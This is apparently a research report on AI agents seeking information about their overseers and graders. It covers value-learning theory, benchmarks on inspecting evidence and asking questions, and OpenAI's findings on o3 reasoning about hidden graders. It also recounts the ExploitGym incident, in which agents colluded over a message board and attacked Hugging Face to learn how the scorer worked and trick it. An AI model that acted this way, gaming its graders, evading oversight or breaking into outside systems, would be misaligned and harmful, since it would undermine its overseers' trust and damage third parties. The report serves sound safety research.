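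The two rewards can differ for an agent that makes mistakes. The agent in an earlier example reads the overseer's type backwards 30% of the time but always believes its reading. Looking worsens its expected Brier score for a bold patch from 0.250 to 0.282, yet its uncertainty about the type still falls from one bit to zero. If it were rewarded for reducing its own uncertainty, it would earn the full bit each time, so it would have a reason to look even if it knew its error rate and expected its forecasts to get worse. A reward for learning progress would be negative here, at about −0.12 if calculated from the average scores, provided that the agent saw enough verdicts to measure its errors. The idealized agents in Leike's thesis always conditionalize correctly, so they never face this problem.

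### Why a reward maximizer may stop exploring

An agent that wants only reward explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) explain in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* why such an agent can explore too little. A *Bayes-optimal* agent maximizes expected reward according to its own probabilities. If one wrong action could cause a permanent loss, it avoids the actions it considers dangerous, so it never gets the evidence that would correct it if those actions are in fact safe.

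Suppose the overseer is strict or lenient at random each day, and a file shows which. The agent earns 6 a day without the file and an average of 7.5 with it. The agent thinks there is a probability q that the overseer permanently shuts down any agent that opens the file. Its expected earnings from opening the file are therefore (1 − q) × 7.5 for each remaining day of work, which is more than 6 only if q is below 0.2. If q starts at 0.3, the agent leaves the file closed every day. It then gets no evidence about what would happen if it opened the file, so q stays at 0.3 even if the overseer wouldn't shut it down.

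An agent would be much more willing to risk a penalty it could recover from. Suppose the overseer rejected only the work from days when the agent opened the file. Even an agent that was 90% sure of this penalty would open the file once to test it if it had more than 36 days of work left, because the 10% chance of earning an extra 1.5 every day would outweigh the 90% chance of losing 6 once.

Leike proves that a bad prior can make an ideal agent behave in almost any way. For a fixed policy that a computer could follow, such as "never open the overseer's files", a *dogmatic prior* gives a probability of, say, 99% to worlds where any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. If the highest possible total reward is 1, departing is worth at most 0.01, so the agent obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. While it obeys, the dangerous worlds look exactly like their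 harmless counterparts, so it finds no evidence against them.

Like the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues, such an agent can stay wrong about the results of actions it never tries, even if it otherwise predicts its overseer well. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that an information-seeking agent, by contrast, also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

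*Thompson sampling* is another way to make an agent explore. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while, and then draws again. With q at 0.3, it would draw "opening the file is harmless" seven times in ten and then open the file. Leike proves that the expected gap between what this agent earns and the most it could earn shrinks to zero in every environment among its hypotheses. Bayes-optimal agents have no such guarantee. If the hypotheses include every computable environment, there is always some environment in which a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring and keeps earning less than it could.

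The guarantee for Thompson sampling is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent with the best that is still possible from its current position. If the overseer shuts the agent down for good, the best possible reward from then on is zero, so the agent counts as optimal even though it earns nothing. By the agent's own probabilities, opening the file had an expected reward of 0.7 × 7.5 = 5.25 a day, compared with 6 for leaving it closed, so the Bayes-optimal agent was right to refuse.

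Thompson sampling also did worse than the approximately Bayes-optimal agent in the mazes that Aslanides and colleagues used. It picked a tile where the dispenser might be, went there and waited, which is a slow way to search. If the tile was too far away for its planner, it did nothing useful. The gap was smaller when both agents had the same computing time. A compromise called BayesExp pursues reward by default, but seeks information for a while when the expected information gain is above a threshold that falls over time.

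### Agents that learn their goals from people

All of these agents have a fixed objective. An agent that learns its objective from people while it works has another reason to care about their answers, because the answers determine what will count as success. In Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), an agent gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two possible goals, baking cakes and causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmers, whose answer will determine which goal is correct.

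Suppose the agent judges every outcome by its current values, which are split evenly between cakes and deaths, so each is worth 0.5. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5. If it asks, it will end up with either one cake or three deaths, worth an average of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, so it prefers not to ask. Its mistake is judging its later actions by its earlier values. If it judged each outcome by the goal it would have after the answer, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it would ask.

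Correcting this mistake is not enough. Even if the agent knows the programmers would say "cake", asking now leads to one cake and a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay divided between cake and death, so it can cause three deaths and get 1.5. The agent avoids asking its overseers because it predicts their answer perfectly. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have been eager to ask.

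*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates such incentives with a child choosing a career. The child can ask either its mother or its father, and will adopt whichever career that parent names. Becoming a banker is easy and yields a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor yields 1. How much the child can gain by choosing whom to ask depends on what it believes about the parents.

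| The child's belief about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| They answer independently, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

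A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the goal it expects to learn. In the last row, the child picks its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. If asking the mother subtracted 1 from the child's total and asking the father subtracted nothing, the child would still ask the mother and end with 9 instead of 1. Yet a child already sure of either goal would not ask the mother, because doing so would only lower its total, so asking her is the worse choice by the standard of both goals.

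Reading an overseer's internals can create this problem. In the middle row, asking either parent is worth (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. Suppose the child can first read both parents' diaries, which reveal what each would answer but don't count as an answer. There is a 75% chance that at least one parent would say "banker", and the child can then ask that parent. Its expected reward rises to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75. The diaries are therefore worth 2.25 to the child, although they don't indicate which career it should choose. A coding agent with two reviewers could similarly use their notes to decide which one to ask for instructions. The notes would not help it choose if the reviewers always agreed.

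### When the incentive disappears

A process is *unriggable* if no policy changes the expected goal. This prevents an agent from pushing towards an easy goal on average, but the agent may still be able to manipulate what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule, so that it will want its own side to lose. "White wins" and "black wins" remain equally likely goals, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

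The stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, which means that facts about the environment fix the goal and the agent can only discover them. In symbols, for every goal R and complete history h,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where μ ranges over the possible environments. The parents who always agree satisfy this, because the right goal is settled before the child asks. Learning the goal is then like learning any other fact, so Good's theorem applies on its usual assumptions. The agent has no reason to avoid a free answer, and no reason to prefer one parent to the other because of what that parent will say.

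Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the set of possible environments is large enough, the reverse is also true in expectation. Armstrong and colleagues also present a "counterfactual" method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

Armstrong had earlier stated two conditions for an agent that assigns probabilities to possible goals. It must judge its future actions by the goals it will have then, and it must satisfy what he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. For every goal u, action a and fact k, the agent's current probability of u given k must equal the probability it expects to give u after taking a, if k is true. An agent that met these conditions and knew it would hear "cake" would already value only cake. Asking and not asking would both be worth 1, so it would gain nothing by not asking.

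The condition has to hold for every fact k, because it can hold on average and still leave the agent preferring not to ask. Suppose the agent can make three cakes or one death, or else one cake or three deaths, and will find out which before it acts. It also expects that, if it asks, the programmers will say "the right goal is the harder one". The probabilities that cake and death are the right goal each stay at 0.5 on average, but hearing this answer would lower the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so it would rather not ask. The full condition rules this out. If deaths are easier, asking would move the probability of "death" from 0.5 to 0, so the condition requires that probability to be 0 before the agent asks, given that deaths are easier.

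Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets the second condition, which may be too strict to be useful. His alternative is an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goal. When its goal changes from u to v, its utility becomes

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails)

The added terms make up for whatever the agent expects to lose from the change and take away whatever it expects to gain. If it expected 1.5 from its old goal and expects 1 from the new one, it receives an extra 0.5. Its expected total is 1.5 either way, so it has no reason to encourage or prevent the change.

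Such an agent also has no reason to ask what its overseer wants. To make a tiny gain under its present goal, it would even give up anything it will value after that goal changes. A developer could add a reward for asking, but this would upset the balance. Armstrong warns that an agent with a built-in drive to learn its values will sometimes avoid an answer, such as when it expects someone to contradict what it has already learned.

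## What experiments show about agents that look and agents that do not

The theories above are about idealized agents with explicitly stated objectives. Nobody can directly read the objective of a trained language model, so researchers make information available to it and observe whether it looks. Most experiments so far concern information about a task, and only a few concern information about whoever judges the work.

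### Looking before a launch

Tafveez's experiment on safety evidence uses a benchmark called SAFE. The model plays a professional, such as a clinical director in charge of an emergency triage assistant, who must decide whether to deploy an AI system. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and a delay or cancellation earns 0. The model can deploy at once or inspect some evidence first. If it inspects, it sees a finding and then chooses to halt, proceed or deploy with a partial fix.

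The 900 scenarios combine five fields of work, three probabilities that inspection will turn up a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), four levels of severity, five consequences of inspecting and three ways of presenting the evidence. Severity runs from a mislabeled setting in the documentation to a systematic bias against a protected group. In four of the five consequence conditions, the agent loses 0, 10, 30 or 60 points for inspecting. In the fifth, asking for the evidence triggers a mandatory review that may cancel the project. Tafveez ran each scenario five times with each model. The rates below come from the scenarios that simply offered a named report.

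| Model | Inspected, all scenarios | Negligible severity | High severity | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | Near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

Severity made the most difference to whether models inspected, mainly between the low and medium levels. Larger point deductions for inspecting also made every model except Opus much less likely to do it.

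We can judge these rates against what an agent that maximized its points would do, assuming that every problem makes the deployment fail and that an agent halts when it finds one. If p is the probability of a problem and c is the number of points deducted for inspecting, deploying without inspecting earns 100(1 − p) − 150p points on average. Inspecting first earns 100(1 − p) − c, because the agent gets 0 instead of −150 when there is a problem. So inspecting gains 150p − c.

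At a probability of 10%, the evidence is worth 15 points, so the agent should inspect if it costs 0 or 10 but not if it costs 30 or 60. At 40%, the evidence is worth 60 points, so the agent should inspect at costs of 0, 10 or 30 and would break even at 60. At 70%, it is worth 105 points, and the agent should always inspect. Across the four numerical costs, the agent's inspection rate should rise from 50% to 100% as the probability goes from 10% to 70%. The rates of the three models that had room to increase rose by only 13 to 21 percentage points.

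This comparison is a bit too strict. The prompts never state that a problem causes a failure, and they describe the negligible problems as having no functional impact. A careful reader might conclude that only medium and high severity problems threaten the launch. Probability would then matter in only half of the scenarios, and the agent's inspection rate should rise by about 25 points on average instead of 50. Sonnet's rise of 21 points is close to that. Even then, GPT-5.5 and o3 responded only about half as much as they should have, and o3 inspected slightly less often at 70% than at 40%, which neither reading justifies.

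Tafveez also changed one feature at a time in cases where a model had skipped the evidence. Removing the cost made the model inspect in 91–100% of these cases, and raising the severity did so in 79–100%. Raising the probability to 70% changed the decision in 66% of cases for Opus, 30% for Sonnet, 19% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for o3. Many of the skipped cases presumably involved minor problems, for which a higher probability gives little reason to look. But describing the evidence as a named report instead of a pile of background records changed 48–80% of decisions in cases chosen for being sensitive to that wording. The new wording added no information about the risk, so calculation can't fully explain the decisions.

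### Whether models avoid knowing

People sometimes avoid information because knowing would oblige them to act, which economists call strategic ignorance. Tafveez tested models for this in 50 scenarios, varying whether inspecting deducted 60 points and whether the model would have to fix any problem it found. In one version with this duty, the model was also warned that the fix might delay or cancel the project.

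| Condition | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty to fix | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, duty to fix | 100% | 96% | 100% | 86% |
| Free, duty to fix, possible cancellation | 100% | 90% | 100% | 40% |
| 60 points, no duty to fix | 72% | 32% | 33% | 18% |

The duty alone deterred almost no agents from inspecting. The threat to the project accounted for most of the drop in o3's inspection, and an agent that wanted points would care about that threat too. When agents lost 60 points for inspecting, adding the duty made two models inspect more often. GPT-5.5 went from 33% to 47%, or 55% with the warning about cancellation, and Opus went from 72% to over 90% in both versions. Tafveez suggests that mentioning obligations may make inspecting seem like part of the normal procedure. The main experiment is consistent with this, since the threat of a mandatory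 review brought inspection back to nearly 100% for every model except o3, which also inspected more.

o3 may still be a partial exception. In 25 cases where it had skipped the evidence and faced a duty to fix problems, removing the duty made it look 64% of the time. The same change moved 8% of Sonnet's cases and none of GPT-5.5's. These were cases where the model had already declined to look, so they show that duties can put o3 off but not how often they do. No model ever explained a decision to skip by calling ignorance an advantage, though a model with that motive might not state it.

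SAFE is a preprint by a single author, and its choices are hypothetical. The model learns from the prompt that the evidence exists and how many points it must give up to see it, so the experiment can't show whether a model would think of looking unprompted. The evidence is also about a project rather than an overseer, and a model that gives up 30 points to learn whether a triage system is safe might not try to find out how anyone grades its decision.

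### Answers left in plain sight

Models in SAFE mostly acted on what they found, halting in 88–100% of cases where the finding called for it. But SAFE gives models the finding and prompts them for a decision in the same message. An agent working through a long task gets no such prompt, and it may fail to use information that would help it a lot.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. They tested agents on Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) and AppWorld (everyday jobs such as managing email and calendars). In the first two, the solution was in a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, it was available through a command described in its help text as returning the complete solution to the task.

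The table gives the share of runs in which the agent saw that the solution existed, followed by the share in which it went on to read, run or request it.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% saw, 37.1% used | 98.2% saw, 17.4% used | 97.5% saw, 0.5% used |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% saw, 49.9% used | 53.4% saw, 5.9% used | 100% saw, 0.3% used |
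| Command A Reasoning, trained on terminal tasks | 79.7% saw, 50.3% used | 93.9% saw, 14.8% used | 90.8% saw, 6.3% used |

A more explicit label didn't help. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened the file in only 7% of runs when the file name identified it as the solution to that specific task and included a request to read it first.

The value of information does not easily explain this. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b solved 44.5% of tasks when the environment contained no solution, and 81.7% when the prompt told it to find and run the solution file. Opening a file takes one command, so an agent that had weighed that effort against a gain of this size would have opened the file every time.

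Engländer and colleagues had a language model read what the agents wrote after seeing the solution and leaving it alone. It found no case, on any benchmark, of an agent suspecting a trap. Some agents may have thought that using the file would be cheating, but at most 4.9% of these runs included a stated preference for solving the task independently. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% never mentioned the solution. This check covers only what the agents wrote, but it suggests that most of them read past the solution rather than refusing it. Theories of information aversion concern agents that consider an offer and decline it, so they don't apply here.

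Several changes made agents more likely to use the solution:

- With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs instead of 11%. In AppWorld, more reasoning made almost no difference.
- On SWE-Bench, agents that had only a basic command line used it more often than agents that also had a file editor, although the editor generally helped them solve more tasks. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing by habit before they have looked around.
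- A message asking the agent to reflect, sent just after it saw the file, raised use from 37% to 53%.

Training data also affected how often agents used the planted solution. Command A trained on AppWorld's own tasks solved more of them on a single attempt than the version trained on a wider range of terminal tasks (44.2% against 34.5%), but it used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Engländer and colleagues think this may be because training examples show experts whose plans always work out, so the agent learns to look for particular things and ignore the rest. They tried three kinds of training to correct this, but none worked.

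None of these models was among the strongest of 2026, and a stronger one might notice more. Still, a coding agent that lists a folder and sees its reviewer's rulebook won't necessarily open it, even if doing so would clearly help the agent.

### Questions that agents do not ask

An agent can also learn what someone wants by asking. The answers are closer to information about an overseer, because the person who knows what a task requires will often judge the result too.

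*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary details removed or made unclear. For example, one database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated human, which supplies a detail if the question is about one of the gaps and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. The success rates below count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

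| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, all details given | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |

Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking for missing details. The results therefore exaggerate how often agents fail in ordinary work, where a reasonable guess is often good enough. The scoring is also harsh, since an agent that misses one detail fails the whole task. Opus asked about 62% of the gaps in the database tasks. An agent with a 62% chance of spotting each of four gaps independently would spot all four in only about 15% of attempts.

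The GPT models rarely asked questions and started work on confident assumptions, while Gemini asked more about the database tasks but often too vaguely to get an answer. Even an agent willing to ask has to explore before it knows what to ask. When Opus had only the task description and could not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 63% to 11%.

Similarly, The Decoder reports that almost none of the 22 models tested on ProactiveBench asked for help when something blocked their view of an object in a picture. Instead, they made up an answer or declined to give one.

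Agents can get better at asking about missing details. Elfeki and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters by rewarding it for asking about more of the gaps with fewer wasted questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between databases and software. In *Ask or Assume* (2026), having a separate agent spot missing details raised the share of tasks solved from 61.2% to 69.4%. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards questions that reduce the agent's uncertainty about the user's goal and make its later actions more reliable. The second part of that reward matters because an agent that misreads its evidence can become more certain while becoming less accurate.

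In all these experiments, the answers were correct and helped the agent. Agents that fail to ask questions with helpful answers might fail to ask questions with misleading answers just as often, but nobody has tested this.

### Models that think about their graders

Although a model can overlook a file labeled as the solution, OpenAI's models reasoned a great deal about their grader. OpenAI studied part of the reinforcement learning that went into o3, before any safety training, and looked for *metagaming*, or reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, a model is metagaming if it reasons about what hidden tests will check while it fixes a bug.

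Metagaming became more common during this training, in tests of both alignment and ability. On the alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model said it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were about alignment. In one test, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the change. The model also searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed was there.

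In one test, OpenAI told the model that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. The model's reasoning about being in an evaluation then increased a lot over training. It did not when OpenAI reversed the rule, so that a score below the threshold would block deployment. The model seems to have reasoned more about the evaluation when there was something to gain by gaming it.

There is little sign that this thinking made the model better at understanding its overseers. When researchers directly asked it to tell real transcripts from evaluations, its ability to do so did not significantly improve over the same period of training. OpenAI takes this as a hint that the model's inclination changed more than its ability. This is one of the more informative results for this report's question because the model's interest in oversight grew while one measure of its knowledge about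 oversight stayed flat. The result does not show that the thinking made any forecast worse.

One transcript comes closer to showing that. The model was given a multiple-choice question about a virus and had to say whether the text was part of a process by which developers oversee its behavior. In the reasoning that OpenAI published, it tried to work out which dataset the question came from and which answer the dataset's makers would have marked correct. It partly recalled several datasets, chose "no", changed to "yes", and went back and forth for pages. Its final answer was wrong. A model that had simply considered the question might have done better, but a single transcript can't establish this, and OpenAI chose this one as an illustration. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a skeptical reply, questions whether such transcripts show metagaming.

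*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes similar behavior in the same model. Almost anything related to reward led the model to reason at length about the environment's real purpose, including layered guesses about what "they" wanted it to think they wanted. Such reasoning can support almost any conclusion, so more of it does not necessarily improve a forecast.

Later alignment training had mixed effects on metagaming, which fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% in one test, barely changed in another (62.1% to 58.3%), and more than doubled in a third (23.5% to 54.5%). OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in the first test stopped thinking about oversight or just stopped writing it down. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic.

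### Agents that went looking for the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible because of an oversight in the benchmark. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not intended, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

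METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated agents that broke into a company during a test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to get the answers.

By then the agents already knew how to produce the flag for any task, but they worried about whether it would count. The ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that a scoring model would review the record of their work and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face would reveal more about the scorer, so that they could fool it.

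The agents were wrong about their overseer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented this check, and the agents could have passed with the flags they had. This is the closest real case to the earlier example of the outdated rulebook. An agent that had never read the paper might have submitted its flag and succeeded. But the task instructions also warned that other methods would fail, so the agents might have believed the same thing without the paper. If reading the paper did make their forecasts worse, nothing suggests that they expected it to.

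Some agents sacrificed their own runs, submitting their work so that the others could see how the scoring process responded. The agents that recruited these volunteers looked for ones with little budget left, and argued that an agent that had already seen an illegitimate flag had no score to lose. This effort to find the agents with the least to lose looks much more like calculated information-seeking than habit.

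*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the most common reason for joining in the agents' own reasoning was to learn how the scorer works so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure that the group could share. The circumstances support the main finding, since many agents were already sure that their task was impossible and so would have had no use for a legitimate solution.

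On the other hand, three investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes they didn't notice for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators could not run new tests on the main model involved, and METR says only that the attack "seemed" to have this motive.

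The evidence for the motive is also stronger for the group than for each agent. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. METR found that these agents thought joining would help the shared research and were generally inclined to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught agents to collaborate in some situations. Many of the 700 agents may therefore have had little interest of their own in the scorer.

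### Why some agents ignore answers and others chase the grader

It is strange that some agents left a solution unopened in their own folder while others attacked a company to learn how a scorer worked. The agents ran on different models, which may be part of the reason. Engländer and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

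Training is another likely cause. Engländer and colleagues found that training on examples from a narrow set of tasks made agents less likely to use what they came across. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts, and OpenAI's results suggest that it can make a model think about graders more. Both effects could occur in one model, which would then overlook an unexpected file but still think hard about hidden tests.

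The agents with planted solutions also had less reason to look elsewhere, because they could often solve their tasks in the usual way. Many of the ExploitGym agents had no legitimate way to succeed. As far as they knew, once they had the flag, only the scorer could keep them from passing, and they had days to work on getting past it. They were also searching for information about the scorer, whereas the planted solutions appeared in output that agents had requested for another purpose. And one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others through the message board.

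The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6% of them. A behavior that few agents show can look universal when those agents find each other. Engländer and colleagues instead report averages over all runs.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. A good start would be to give one model both possible and impossible tasks, and plant either a solution or a copy of the grader's code in each. If stakes are the main cause, the model should often ignore the planted file when it can do the task and open it when it can't. If training has taught it to seek out graders in particular, it should open the grader's code more often than the solution even when the task is easy.

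### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to let an agent observe its overseer when the agent knows that observing will make its forecasts worse. The closest result comes from a human study, in which the students preferred random interviews to none, although nobody had told them that interviews lowered accuracy.

Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Experimenters could give half of a group of coding agents, chosen at random, a folder that contains a reviewer's current rules among several outdated sets with nearly the same wording. All the agents would then forecast the reviewer's verdicts on the same patches. If the agents with the folder had clearly worse Brier scores, the experimenters would know that looking in the folder makes forecasts worse.

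They can then tell new agents about the result and let each one decide whether to open the folder. Before deciding, each agent should state the score it expects with the folder and without it. These estimates would help show whether an agent opened the folder because it didn't believe the warning. The training version of o3 often didn't believe researchers who told it about human review. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) offer another way around this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They give models contrasting beliefs through training instead of relying on the prompt.

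Experimenters should also vary the agents' reward. If an agent earns points only for accurate forecasts and opens the folder even though it expects this to make its forecasts worse, it is acting from habit or wants something other than points. If it earns points for approved patches instead, it may reasonably accept worse forecasts to get more patches approved, so the experimenters would also have to measure whether the folder helps agents get approval. About 90 choices under each kind of reward would usually be enough to detect the difference if agents opened the folder 50% of the time under one and 30% under the other. For comparison, SAFE's full set of scenarios called for 4,500 choices from each model.
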